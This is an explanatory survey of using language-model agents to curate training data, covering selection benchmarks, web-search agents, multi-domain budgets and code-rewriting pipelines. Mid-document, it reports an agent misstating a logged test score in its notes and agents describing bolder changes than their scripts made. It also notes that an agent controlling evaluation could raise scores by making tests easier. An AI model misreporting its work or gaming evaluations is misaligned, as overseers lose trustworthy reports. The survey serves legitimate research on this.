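# Using language-model agents to select, rewrite and judge training data

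## What an agent does when it prepares training data

Agentic data curation is the use of language-model agents to select, rewrite and judge the examples used to train another language model. Engineers used to do all of this themselves. They gathered text, discarded what looked useless, wrote or bought more examples, trained a model, studied its test results and changed the data again. Companies and universities have now handed parts of this cycle, and sometimes all of it, to a *curating agent*, a language model that works with files, scripts and training jobs and decides what goes into the training data. The model trained on this data is the *target model*.

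A language model on its own cannot open a file or start a training job. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook definition of an agent: a language model plus a *harness*, the ordinary program code that builds the model's prompts, runs the tools it calls and keeps track of what has happened so far. In data work, the harness also controls which files the agent may read or change, and checks each dataset before training starts.

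### The stages of training and their data

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns from a very large amount of text to predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents in unusual detail a public collection of 15 trillion tokens, taken from 96 snapshots of Common Crawl, an archive of the public web. Curating text at this scale mostly means removing it. Raw web pages contain menus, gibberish and copies of other pages, which can make a model worse if it trains on them, but removing too much leaves too little to train on.

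Supervised fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further, to imitate good answers. In *Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022), each example consists of an instruction, an optional input and an output. The instruction might ask for an essay about school safety, and the model learns to produce the essay given as the output. If developers want the target model to act as an agent, each example is a *trajectory*, the full record of a task, including the definitions of the available tools, the calls to them, the results and the final answer. *ZGCM-1* (2026), the report on an open model for mathematics and web search, describes data of this kind and reports that fine-tuning on agent trajectories alone produced a worse agent than mixing in general examples throughout.

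In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own attempts, a scoring procedure marks them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The data therefore consists of questions and a way to mark the attempts. A sum can be marked against the correct result, but an open question is often marked with a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria that a *judge*, another language model, applies to each attempt. *Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), a project at Meta, generated questions about computer science papers, with about 13 criteria for each question. The difficulty of the questions matters a great deal, because training has little to reinforce when many of the model's attempts score zero.

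A single curation strategy can produce data for more than one training stage. In *CurateEvo* (2026), one strategy turns a raw corpus into both a fine-tuning set and a reinforcement-learning set.

### One round of the loop

A curating agent works in rounds. It starts from a *candidate pool*, the existing examples from which it may choose, and a budget, the number it may keep. Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, wrote the task down in a compact form. Call the pool D and the budget B. The agent writes a *data policy* π, an executable rule, usually a script, that turns the pool into a training set π(D) of at most B examples. A training procedure T takes the starting model M₀ and this set and produces a trained model, and an evaluation E gives that model a mark. The score of the policy is

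S(π) = E(T(M₀, π(D)))

and the agent's task is to find a π with a high S. Looking at the examples gives hints about S but not its value. Each value costs a training run.

The agent begins each round by reading the task description and looking through the pool to see where the examples come from, how long they are and what is wrong with some of them. It then forms an idea, writes it as a script, runs the script and submits the resulting set. In the set-up of Kang and colleagues, the harness checks the set's format and size and searches it for questions and answers from the tests. If the set fails, the harness returns it to the agent before any training. Otherwise the set goes through T and E, and the agent receives an overall score and a score for each test, writes a note on what it tried, and begins again.

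The agent's steps can be small. In one of their sessions, it had to choose 10,000 examples from a pool of about 665,000, most of them conversations about images. It took 2,000 from each of five image sources, and the model trained on them averaged 33.23 over eight tests. Its next script took more examples from two of the sources and fewer from others. The average fell to 32.56, and the agent dropped the change.

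Everything in the formula except π stays the same from round to round. *CaliMem* (2026), which applies the loop to fields such as biology, explains that with a fixed pipeline, a difference in score between two rounds comes from the change in the data policy. If the agent could also alter the settings of T, nobody could tell whether a higher score came from better examples or better settings. Control over E would be worse, because the easiest way to raise a score is to make the test easier. Kang and colleagues restart every round from the same untouched model, M₀, so that the fifth dataset's score does not reflect what the model learned from the first four.

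Some systems deliberately let the agent choose the starting model as well as the data. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), the agent chooses which of the models it has trained so far to train next. Development teams do much the same, but the final score then depends on a whole sequence of choices, so it is weak evidence about any single dataset.

Even with a fixed pipeline, two training runs on equally good data can get different scores by chance. Penedo and colleagues therefore trained two models for each version of their dataset, with different random samples and different starting seeds, and averaged the scores. A score also holds only for one M₀ and one T, and a policy that suits a small model may not suit a large one. *DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) provides fairly encouraging evidence on this. The ranking of its filtering methods stayed largely the same over training budgets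 that spanned four orders of magnitude, though the models were trained to match images with captions.

The mark from E can be an *in-loop score*, which the agent sees and uses to decide its next change, or a *held-out score*, which comes from test data that plays no part in any of the agent's decisions. *Agentic Data Engineering for LLMs* (Ding, Shen and colleagues, 2026) let agents choose mathematics data by their results on the 2024 problems of a school competition, then tested the selected model on the 2025 problems, among others. If a held-out score guides a later revision, it becomes in-loop feedback, and the revised policy needs fresh test data. An agent that searches long enough for high in-loop scores will find some that are high by luck, so the held-out score is the better guide to whether the data improved the model.

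### How much people hand over

When a developer reports that a model curated its data, people may still have made nearly all the decisions. This happens when people write a fixed scoring prompt and the model only applies it to each example, without receiving any information about the model being trained.

FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, was built this way by Penedo and colleagues.

The FineWeb team used Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding a point for each criterion a page met. To cover all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, they trained a much smaller model to imitate these grades and kept the pages with a predicted grade of 3 or more, about 1.3 trillion tokens. A test model trained on these pages scored 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, against 46% for one trained on all of FineWeb. The team itself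 decided to have Llama 3 focus on grade-school and middle-school knowledge, so that it would not favour research abstracts, and chose the threshold of 3 after comparing test results.

The prompt is still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adds only the language of the page to it, and *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) used a newer Llama model to apply it to 500,000 German documents. The prompt's faults carry over to these later uses. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026), human raters followed the same instruction on 100 pages and graded them on average 0.77 points lower than the model did. Those were pages whose predicted grade had shifted most after a rewrite in the style of Wikipedia, so the gap may well be smaller on ordinary pages.

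An agent that writes the selection rule makes more of the decisions. People state the goal and the budget, and the agent looks at the pool and decides whether to select by source, length, difficulty or something nobody suggested. If it stops there, it never finds out whether the rule worked. People delegate the most when the agent also reads the trained model's scores and revises its rule over repeated rounds, as in the loop above. They then choose only the pool, the budget and the tests.

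*DataEnvGym* (Khan, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) describes a testbed in which a teacher agent writes training examples for a student model, and compares agents that received the student's errors after each round with agents that did not. This feedback added 3.5 points in the setting that gave the agent the most freedom, 2.05 points when the software sorted the student's results by skill, and 1.08 points when the agent could only choose which skills to subdivide and which to give more data. On these figures, feedback helps, but less when the designers have built in more structure.

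Some systems fall between these arrangements. Kulikov and colleagues' agent revises a question after seeing how a weak and a strong model answer it, but before anyone trains a model on it. This test takes far less compute than a training run, but it measures how hard the question is, which is not quite the same as how much a model would learn from it.

### From hand-written filters to agents

Early web datasets relied on hand-written rules. C4, a filtered crawl that many later models used, kept only lines that ended in punctuation and dropped pages that contained a curly bracket or the dummy text "lorem ipsum". Trained classifiers followed. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a simple classifier to distinguish Wikipedia, books and a curated set of web pages from raw Common Crawl, then favoured the pages that resembled the curated ones. It deliberately let some low-scoring pages through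 to keep a little variety (*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, 2020). *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several kinds of model-based filter and found that a lightweight text classifier called fastText still worked best.

Language models began to write the data with Self-Instruct in 2022. Wang and colleagues started from 175 tasks they had written themselves. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, asked for new ones, and kept an instruction only if its wording differed enough from every instruction already in the collection. This produced 52,445 instructions. The filters were crude, and when a team member checked a sample of 200 examples, only 54% were valid in every part. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on the collection still raised its score on unfamiliar tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, which suggests that flawed examples can teach a model the form of a good answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*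 (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used one model both to write instructions to match existing web texts and to pick the best of the resulting pairs.

DataComp, also from 2023, contributed a controlled experiment for comparing datasets. Gadre and colleagues offered a pool of 12.8 billion image-text pairs and invited people to propose datasets, whereas earlier machine-learning contests had usually fixed the dataset and invited better algorithms. They fixed the training code and computing budget, and scored each dataset by how well the trained model did on 38 tests. To compare large and small datasets fairly, they also fixed the number of examples processed in training, counting repeats, so a dataset half the size gets twice as many passes.

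In FineWeb, people ran the loop themselves. To find new filters, Penedo and colleagues computed more than fifty statistics on a better and a worse version of the same crawl, derived 16 candidate rules from the differences, trained test models on the filtered data and kept three rules. Together these rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The whole project took more than 70 trained models and an estimated 80,000 GPU-hours. Much of this work is routine: writing a filter, training a model, comparing the results and adjusting the filter. DataEnvGym automated a similar loop in the same year, using agents that wrote training examples, though each round continued training the student model from the previous round.

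In 2026, Kang and colleagues placed general-purpose coding agents inside a fixed pipeline modeled on DataComp. Earlier research agents had mostly changed the training code and left the data alone.

Developers describe the shift in general terms. Kulikov and colleagues at Meta write that performance improvements come increasingly from data that models create, and they expect work on data to matter at least as much as work on architectures and training recipes. NVIDIA's *Data for Agents* (2026), a post about the company's open datasets, lists model-written material that NVIDIA used to enhance Common Crawl for pretraining and to improve mathematical reasoning. The post also says that such data does not remove the need for "grounding, lineage, curation, evaluation, and human judgment", and calls the field "still more craft than formula". Both companies have an interest in the practice, since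 Meta's researchers invented a method for it and NVIDIA supplies chips and data-generation software. Neither publication gives a figure for how much of a commercial model's training data an agent chose or wrote.

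## Choosing examples from existing datasets

Choosing among existing examples is the simplest job for a curating agent. It is also the easiest to study, because only the list of examples changes between attempts. Kang and colleagues built a benchmark for this job, Curation-Bench, around the loop described above. Their agents chose from a pool that people had already collected. Other researchers have had agents search for datasets online, which is closer to what engineers do but makes the results harder to interpret.

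### One submission, step by step

In the main task of Curation-Bench, the agent picks 10,000 conversations from LLaVA-665K, a public pool of 665,298, to train LLaVA-1.5-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. More than half of the conversations in the pool are about everyday photographs from the COCO collection. Conversations from four smaller sources cover objects in photographs (Visual Genome and GQA), book covers (OCR-VQA) and photographs that contain writing (TextVQA). The remaining 40,688 conversations are text only.

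The agent works at a command line inside a closed container. The container holds the pool, a description of the task, a starter script that picks examples at random, logs of the agent's earlier rounds and a small program for submitting datasets. The agent can read the pool but not change it. It can rewrite the script freely, but the harness blocks access to the training settings, the test code and the contamination check.

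When the agent submits a selection, the harness checks that the file loads, that it has an image column and a text column, and that the number of rows fits the budget. It also audits the selection for contamination by comparing every question and answer with those in the tests, ignoring capitalization and punctuation. The audit looks for exact copies and for pairs whose eight-word sequences overlap with a test item's by at least 80%. If exact copies reach 10% for a test, or near-copies reach 20%, the agent has to revise its selection. Exact copies at 5% or near-copies at 10% trigger only a warning, so a small amount of test material can get through.

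Once the harness accepts a dataset, the agent cannot change it for the rest of that round. The harness trains the original LLaVA model on the dataset for one pass and runs eight tests, which range from multiple-choice exam questions to reading text in pictures. A separate model, Qwen3.5-27B, grades the answers that need a judge. The harness converts the results to a scale of roughly 0 to 100, averages them and returns the scores to the agent.

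Agents have little trouble with these mechanics. In more than 500 rounds across over 50 sessions, fewer than ten rounds crashed for reasons other than outside incidents.

### Results with 10,000 examples

Kang and colleagues gave the task to four agents, each for three sessions of ten rounds. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran on the model Opus 4.7, and OpenAI's Codex ran on GPT-5.4. The other two agents ran on the open models Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B, both in an open-source harness called OpenHands. The prompt explained the task and the tools but gave no advice on how to choose data. Each session's score is that of its best round.

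| Training data | Average over eight tests |
|---|---|
| None | 28.8 |
| 10,000 at random | 31.9 |
| 10,000, Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| 10,000, Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| 10,000, ARDS (published method) | 33.2 |
| 10,000, Codex | 33.3 |
| 10,000, ICONS (published method) | 33.3 |
| 10,000, Claude Code | 33.7 |
| 100,000 at random | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 | 37.1 |

On their project page, Kang and colleagues lead with the figure of 59%, the share of the full fine-tuning gain that Claude Code recovered with about 1.5% of the pool. Training on the whole pool raises the score from 28.8 to 37.1, a gain of 8.3 points, while training on Claude Code's selection raises it to 33.7, a gain of 4.9 points. The 59% is correct, but it overstates the agent's contribution, because 10,000 examples chosen at random already recover 37% of the full gain. The agent adds the remaining 22 percentage points, or 1.8 points on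 the tests. Its selection still saves a useful amount of training data, since random selection needed 100,000 examples to reach the same score.

The tie with the published methods deserves some caution. Kang and colleagues drew 10,000 examples at random from each of the larger selections that the ICONS and ARDS teams had released from the same pool, rather than rerunning the methods to find the best 10,000. The agents also had ten attempts and saw their results on the same eight tests each time, so their in-loop scores partly reflect luck. One of the printed figures must also be wrong, because the paper gives the range of Claude Code's three sessions as 32.5 to 34.0, and three scores with those extremes can average at most 33.5, which is below the reported average.

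The advantage over random selection was smaller in most of the other fine-tuning settings. With a different pool, or with either of two newer Qwen models as the target, Claude Code beat a random selection of 10,000 examples by 0.4 points. The advantage also shrank when the agent could keep more data. Codex beat random selection by 1.4 points with 10,000 examples, 0.7 with 20,000 and 0.6 with 50,000. This is as expected, since a larger random sample is more likely to include the useful examples. A stronger agent did not always choose better examples. In the same main task, Claude Code scored 34.2 when it ran on Sonnet 4.6, a smaller model than Opus 4.7.

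Kang and colleagues also implemented three general-purpose selection methods and ran each three times on the main task. LESS uses a preliminary training run to estimate how much each candidate would help on the target tasks, then keeps the most helpful. DSIR selects examples so that the frequencies of words and short phrases match those in the target tasks. D4 removes near-duplicates and thins out crowded groups of similar examples, without using the target tasks. D4 scored 32.0, practically the same as random selection, and DSIR scored 32.5.

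LESS scored 33.6 and Claude Code scored 33.7, a difference smaller than the variation of about 0.3 in each method's results. Both used ten times as much computing for selection as for the final training, the agent over its ten rounds. On this task, an agent with no special instructions was about as good as the best conventional method with the same amount of computing. The better argument for the agent is that it needs no redesign for a new problem, whereas an engineer has to adapt LESS to each one.

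Kang and colleagues tested this flexibility on a different task from DataComp, the image-caption contest. The agent chose which of 8.77 million image-caption pairs from the web to keep for training a small CLIP model, which learns from scratch to match images with captions. Every model processed 12.8 million pairs in training, including repeats. The model trained on the whole pool averaged 13.4% over 38 tests. The best existing DataComp filter, which keeps the 30% of pairs that a larger CLIP model scores as the best matches, reached 14.7%. Claude Code's selection reached 16.6%. DSIR and D4 did no better than the whole pool at any of three thresholds. Web captions often have little to do with their images, so good filtering can help far more here than in LLaVA-665K, which people had already curated.

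### Small changes to the mixture

Kang and colleagues printed in full the Claude Code session whose fourth and fifth rounds served as an example earlier. Readers can follow how the agent arrived at its selection, which they couldn't learn from the scores alone. Before the agent began, a random selection scored 32.38.

| Round | The agent's selection | Score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Balanced sources, extra text-in-image questions, no text-only chats | 33.06 | yes |
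| 2 | Balanced sources, longest answers | 32.88 | no |
| 3 | Balanced sources, 500 text-only chats | 32.06 | no |
| 4 | 2,000 from each image source | 33.23 | yes |
| 5 | More Visual Genome and GQA, less COCO and OCR-VQA | 32.56 | no |
| 6 | 2,500 from COCO, 1,875 from each of the others | 33.63 | yes |
| 7 | 3,000 from COCO, 1,750 from each of the others | 32.95 | no |
| 8 | 2,000 from COCO, 2,250 from each text-in-image source | 33.70 | yes |
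| 9 | 1,500 from COCO, more text-in-image and Visual Genome | 33.02 | no |
| 10 | 2,000 from COCO, 2,250 each from GQA and TextVQA | 33.74 | yes |

From round 4 on, the agent only changed how many examples it took from each source. It never assessed which of the 364,100 COCO conversations were worth including. It also overinterpreted small differences in score. Between rounds 6 and 7 it replaced 500 of the 10,000 examples, the score fell by 0.68, and it attributed the drop in its log to "too much COCO". The last improvement, from 33.70 to 33.74, is too small to be meaningful.

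Kang and colleagues used a language model to label every round in their sessions. Two of the labels recorded whether the round introduced a new kind of policy, such as switching from filtering by length to scoring by difficulty, and whether it improved the score. The other two were "grounded", for changes backed by concrete evidence, and "shallow", for changes that reacted to the last score with no real hypothesis. In the session above, only the first two rounds introduced a new kind of policy. Across Claude Code's sessions without extra instructions, 27% of rounds did so, and 47% were shallow. Codex behaved similarly. In one session, it spent three of its ten rounds on new random seeds, none of which raised its best score.

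The agents tend to describe more ambitious changes in their notes than they make in their scripts. They mention diversity or quality, then change a ratio or a length threshold. Kang and colleagues call this "vibe optimization", but they also point out that it is reasonable for an agent with ten attempts. A small change to a working mixture takes a minute to write, and its result is easy to compare with the last one. A new kind of policy may require running a model over tens of thousands of examples, and it will often fail the first time. However, an agent that makes only small changes never moves beyond its first decent idea.

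### Instructions that widen the search

To find out whether better instructions would help, Kang and colleagues wrote four scaffolds for Claude Code. Two gave optional advice. The first listed possible strategies, such as removing duplicates or balancing easy and hard examples. The second gave the agent a library of recipe cards, which Claude Code had written beforehand, one per research paper. Each card described the main steps of a method and the conditions for using it.

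One of the other two scaffolds required the agent to start every round with a written observation from its earlier results, a hypothesis, an expected effect and a minimal change to test the hypothesis. The other required it to base every round on a published method from the cards, adapt the method's actual procedure, and try all four categories of card before returning to one. Both scaffolds banned a list of trivial tricks.

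| Scaffold | Mean score | Best session | New kind of policy | Grounded | Shallow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% | 57% | 47% |
| List of strategies | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% | 51% | 46% |
| Optional recipe cards | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% | 70% | 37% |
| Evidence required | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% | 91% | 9% |
| Published method required | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% | 100% | 0% |

The optional advice changed the agent's plans more than its results. The agent could already name most of the methods but still preferred to adjust quotas. When it had to adapt a published method, it introduced a new kind of policy in 67% of rounds. One of these sessions reached 34.9, the study's best selection result, compared with 34.5 for ICONS and 34.1 for ARDS, each using 100,000 examples.

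Requiring evidence made the agent more disciplined but its datasets worse. The mean score fell to 32.9, well below the result without any scaffold. Kang and colleagues do not isolate the cause, but the demand for a minimal change probably kept the agent close to where it started. In one session, it wrote a long justification for moving 200 of the 10,000 examples from OCR-VQA to COCO, predicting a gain of 0.1 to 0.3 points, and the actual gain was 0.2. In its note, the agent also wrote that an earlier change had cut the score on MMMU, a test with exam questions, from 34.7 to 26.0, but the logged score for that round was 28.7. A round can therefore count as grounded even when the agent misreports the evidence.

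A repeat with Codex followed the same pattern, though with only one session per condition. The score was 33.5 without a scaffold, 33.0 with required evidence and 34.3 with required methods. The benefit of the method scaffold is uncertain. With Claude Code, its mean score was only 0.3 points above the mean without a scaffold, and one of the three sessions scored 32.6, barely better than the best of ten random selections. The scaffold also combines several rules, so it is unclear which ones matter. It seems to give the agent a chance of finding something much better, but with less predictable results.

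### The winning policy

In the session that reached 34.9, the agent began by adapting five published methods, including D4 and one in which a language model grades each example for quality. All five scored below the random selection, which had reached 32.19 in that session. An agent without the scaffold would very likely have gone back to adjusting ratios.

In round 6 the agent tried a substitute for EL2N, a published metric that ranks examples by how wrong the model is about them early in training. The substitute, which takes less compute, was the *loss* of the original LLaVA model, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. The agent kept the 10,000 examples with the highest loss out of 50,000 candidates. The idea is that a model has little to learn from conversations it can already predict. The score rose to 33.71.

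However, two of the eight test scores fell, and the agent suspected that some of the high-loss examples were bad. An example can be hard to predict because the question requires understanding the image, or because the answer is garbled. In round 7 the agent chose examples from a middle band of difficulty, and the score fell to 31.99, slightly below that of the random selection. In round 9 it separated the two cases better by computing the loss on the answers alone, discarding the 5% of candidates with the highest answer loss, and choosing the examples with the highest total loss from the rest. This selection scored 34.86.

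About a third of the 2.67-point gain came from one multiple-choice test, MMBench, where the score rose from 50.1 to 57.1. Most of the other tests improved by smaller amounts. The score for reading text in images fell slightly, although the agents spent most of their effort on that skill in other sessions.

The agent took both parts of this policy from published work. It adapted the loss ranking from EL2N and based the filter on a recipe card about high-quality image captions. Kang and colleagues emphasize that no person designed the policy, which is true of the combination. The agent's own contribution was to notice what had gone wrong in round 6 and pick a second method that addressed it. This was modest but real research, and the agent did it with the scaffold's help.

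Sessions of up to 50 rounds gave better average results than sessions of ten, with no clear plateau. However, the best of 50 attempts will usually beat the best of ten even without any learning. With the method scaffold, the agent found its best policy within ten rounds, and the extra rounds mainly helped the weaker sessions catch up. The same harness can test agents that rewrite the examples they select.

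### Searching beyond the pool

An agent that can only choose from a given pool cannot add what the pool lacks. *DataMaster* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the training algorithm fixed and lets an agent look for more data online. The agent improves a *data state*, which consists of the sources it uses, the examples it takes from them, and the code that cleans these examples and feeds them to the training program.

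DataMaster organizes the work as a tree, in which each node is one task and each branch is a different approach. At a *red* node, the agent searches the web for datasets, checks their format and relevance, and adds the promising ones to a shared pool with a short description. At a *black* node, it picks datasets from this pool, cleans and combines them, starts a training run and receives a score. Each red node leads to up to five black nodes, where the agent tries different uses of the data. A controller then decides whether to refine the branch or look for new data.

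All branches share the pool, so a dataset the agent finds in one branch is available in every other. They also share a memory, which records what the agent did at each node and how it turned out. By default, an agent at a new node sees the records of the parent node and its siblings, and it can look up the others. This should save it from repeating a search or cleaning step that has already failed.

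Training runs are expensive, so the software has to decide which branch to work on next. It uses a formula from the theory of gambling on several slot machines with unknown payouts:

Score(v) = R(v)/N(v) + c · √(log N(parent)/N(v))

Here R(v) is the total reward earned by the branch starting at node v, and N(v) is the number of times the software has visited it. The first term is the branch's average reward. The second term is large when a branch has had few visits compared with its parent, so the software eventually returns to it. A black node earns its training score, a successful red node earns 0.01, and a failed node earns nothing. Every node above it receives the same reward. The software always visits new nodes first. The constant c starts at about 1.41 and falls to 0.5, which shifts the search from exploring toward branches with high average rewards.

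Du and colleagues tested the system in two settings, with GLM-5, an open model, as the agent and a limit of 12 hours per task. One, MLE-Bench Lite, consists of 22 past competitions from the website Kaggle, such as predicting whether a Reddit user's request for a free pizza will succeed. Before the agent worked on the data, the fixed training programs earned a medal in about 36% of the competitions. DataMaster raised this to 68%, counting the best submission anywhere in its tree. An agent that only searched for datasets, paired with Claude Code, which fitted them into the training program, reached 59%, and Claude Code alone reached 36%.

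DataMaster used about 12 hours and $1.61 per competition, while Claude Code used about two hours and 9 cents. Part of DataMaster's lead may therefore come from running longer, which its memory and scheduling make possible but which another agent might also be able to do.

In the second setting, PostTrainBench, the agent started with no data and had to find everything needed to teach Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a small pretrained model, seven skills, including mathematics, programming and medical advice. The model's average score rose from 8.5% to 31.2%, compared with 46.9% for Alibaba's own fine-tuned version. DataMaster's model scored slightly higher than Alibaba's on graduate-level science questions (31.0% against 30.4%) but far lower in school mathematics (49.4% against 87.0%). The low starting score makes the gains look larger than they are, because a model without fine-tuning often fails to answer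 in the expected form, and almost any set of instructions and answers will correct some of that.

Du and colleagues' experiment cannot support their conclusion that the quality of the data matters more than the training schedule. They gave DataMaster's best dataset to DataFlex, a program that adjusts the weight and order of examples during training, and the resulting models averaged only 19.1%, 12 points lower than DataMaster's. Both systems used the same data, so the difference must come from the training.

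A more useful experiment switched off one component at a time on ten of the Kaggle competitions. The full system won medals in nine. Without red nodes it won eight, without black nodes seven, and without memory five, no more than before it started. With only ten competitions, the first two differences could easily be noise, but the effect of memory is much larger. The search for outside data, the system's main novelty, made the smallest difference, although these competitions come with their own training data and probably leave less for a search to add.

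### Five domains and one budget

The agents described so far had to improve either an average score or one task at a time. Developers want a model that is good at many things, but data that helps with one subject can harm another. *ParetoRSI-Gym* asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming at once. The name refers to a Pareto improvement, a change that makes something better and nothing worse.

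The agent finds its own data on Hugging Face, a website where people share datasets, rather than choosing from a given pool. It may download up to 20 gigabytes over five rounds. In each round it has about 30 minutes and can train on at most 15 million tokens and 40,000 examples. It also chooses a few training settings, such as the learning rate. After each round it receives the scores for all five domains and the model's individual answers. It keeps a file of principles from round to round and must either tag each one as a prior belief or cite the score changes that support it. The harness checks these citations against the record.

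The final scores are on held-out questions, which come from the same tests in four domains and from a different test for programming. The team tried Claude Code with Opus 5, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and CheetahClaw, an open-source harness, with DeepSeek's V4 Flash. The target models were three open pretrained models from the Qwen, Ministral and Olmo families, each with three to seven billion parameters.

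For the checkpoint with the best in-loop average, Claude Code raised the held-out scores by an average of 2.3 points and Codex by 0.6, while CheetahClaw lowered them by 0.3. The reported relative gains were 9.2%, 3.1% and 2.9%. CheetahClaw has a relative gain despite losing points because the relative measure gives more weight to subjects in which the model started low. Part of the largest gain, from 23.7 to 38.5 in medicine on Ministral, came from learning to end answers with an option letter, which the untrained model often failed to do. Testing on unseen questions in the same format does not remove this kind of gain from the scores.

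Mathematics scores usually fell, and one session shows why. Claude Code filtered Olmo's mathematics data for concise solutions so that it could fit as many examples as possible into a token budget. But Olmo gets better results when it reasons at length, and training on short solutions lowered its mathematics score by 20.1 points. Individual answers helped the agent correct the mistake in the next round, when it went back to the original model and chose long solutions. The score then rose above its starting level with a seventh as many examples.

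A good balance across subjects was hard to keep once the agent had found one. In a session on Ministral, the second round improved mathematics and programming but left medicine 7.8 points below the original model. The agent discarded that round, returned to the first-round model and replaced the medical data. The resulting model was at least as good as the original in all five subjects, with a gain of 17.4 points in medicine, but two more rounds lost the progress in mathematics. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and target model, the best in-loop average came before the last round. No single checkpoint was best for every subject, either. In 43 of 45 cases, the round with the best in-loop average had a lower held-out score for the subject than some other round, by 2.0 points on average.

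The agents made most of these choices without reading the data closely. Each download returned a short preview and some statistics, but in 49 of the 50 rounds the team logged, the agent did not open a single complete example. It seems to have relied largely on what it already knew about popular datasets. To measure this, the team compared pairs of sessions, dividing the number of datasets that appeared in both by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.24 for two sessions of the same agent and 0.07 for sessions of different agents. Two sessions of one agent were no more alike when they also had the same target model, so each agent apparently favours certain datasets regardless of which model it is supposed to improve.

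An agent's harness may matter as much as its model. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent's model and Qwen as the target, the average gain was 4.3 points in Codex, 2.6 in Claude Code and 0.2 in CheetahClaw. Each result comes from a single run, and scores in individual subjects typically varied by one to three points between training seeds, so the ranking of Codex above Claude Code is uncertain.

For comparison, the team had a person review the examples that an agent had downloaded and decide which to use, with the same budget. On Ministral, the person's choices averaged 39.1 over the five subjects, against 32.2 for the strongest agent, mostly because mathematics rose to 65.7 instead of falling to 34.6. On Olmo, the person was ahead by one point. The team writes that human supervision matched or exceeded the strongest agent on every model, but its reported scores show the person slightly behind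 on Qwen, with 46.5 against 46.9. The person's choices also involved trade-offs, as science fell from 31.9 to 25.9 on Qwen and from 27.7 to 19.7 on Ministral. The strongest agent's data raised science by more than a point on both models.

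## Rewriting examples and writing new ones

An agent that rewrites examples or writes new ones can add material that its data pool lacks. It then has to check whether the new text is correct and whether the target model can learn from it. Some systems have the target model attempt each new question before training on it.

### Rewriting examples from a pool

Kang and colleagues extended their main selection task to include rewriting. Claude Code had the same pool, budget and target model as before, but it could now use a second model, which reads both images and text, to rewrite the examples it picked.

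The agent worked under a stricter version of the scaffold that required evidence. In each round, it had to look at test questions the trained model had got wrong, name a type of failure and pick examples related to it. It then used the tool to rewrite these examples, checked the new versions and submitted them to the usual contamination audit. If the model kept misreading prices on shop signs, for instance, the agent might pick conversations about photographs containing text and use the tool to make the answers more precise.

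| Rewriting tool | Score after 10 rounds | Score after a longer session |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 32.8 | 33.6 (25 rounds) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 33.4 | 34.0 (15 rounds) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 34.1 | 34.7 (20 rounds) |

Rewriting 10,000 examples with templates and no agent gave a score of 32.6, practically the same as the best of ten random selections. Rewriting 100,000 examples this way gave only 33.8, and the agent with the 9B tool did better with 10,000. In the selection experiments, similar instructions had led to a mean score of 32.9, so the rewriting itself probably helped.

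The agent's advantage over templates depended heavily on the tool. After ten rounds, it was 1.5 points with Qwen3.5-9B and 0.2 with Gemma3-4B. Size alone does not explain the difference, because the 2B Qwen model was a better tool than the 4B Gemma model. A larger Qwen model grades some of the test answers, which may have helped the Qwen tools a little, since judge models sometimes score related models higher. The tools are also much newer than LLaVA-1.5-7B, so their rewritten answers can contain knowledge that was never in the pool. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those for selection, which used only text from the original data.

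### Rewriting the curation code

In *CurateEvo*, the agent edits the program that prepares the data rather than editing the examples directly. The program reads a fixed collection of agent trajectories and produces a fine-tuning set, a reinforcement-learning set and a *memory bank*, a store of notes that the trained model can look up while it works. The team ran the system on two collections, one of human-annotated trajectories and one of logs from real users' sessions, mostly with coding agents. They set aside a tenth of each as development tasks.

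Every round starts by training the same Qwen3-4B base model on the program's current output. The trained model then attempts the development tasks. A language model reads each failed trajectory and lists one to three specific weaknesses, with evidence and a suggestion for the curation code. GPT-5.4, working as a coding agent, then revises the program in two steps.

The agent begins with the trained model's failures. If the model keeps repeating a tool call that has just returned an error, the agent might make the program generate new trajectories in which the model recovers from such an error, filter out those that repeat the mistake, and rewrite others to make the correction clearer. It then cuts the training data by removing duplicates, dropping examples the model would learn little from, and truncating long trajectories, but it keeps examples of rare failures.

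The two steps approximate a single objective. For a curation program ρ, it is

J(ρ) = P(ρ) − λ · C(ρ)

where P is the trained model's score on the development tasks, C is the cost of the training data and λ is a weight, set to 0.3. The cost depends on N, the total number of interaction turns in the two training sets:

C = tanh( log(1 + N) / log(1 + 100,000) )

The logarithm makes the penalty mild. Halving the data from 100,000 turns to 50,000 lowers C from 0.762 to 0.735, which changes J by only 0.008. If P is the fraction of tasks solved, the cut is worthwhile as long as P falls by less than 0.8 percentage points. When a revision fails to improve J, the system goes back to the previous program.

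After three rounds, the target model averaged 50.3 on three tests of tool use with the annotated data and 47.7 with the user logs. Reinforcement learning on the uncurated data had produced averages of 24.2 and 21.8. The team reports gains of 3.2 and 2.7 points over the best earlier result on each test, whichever method produced it. The competing method with the highest average was EnvScaler, which generates practice environments and used a larger, 8B target model. The team's model beat EnvScaler by 5.0 points with the annotated data and 4.2 with the logs.

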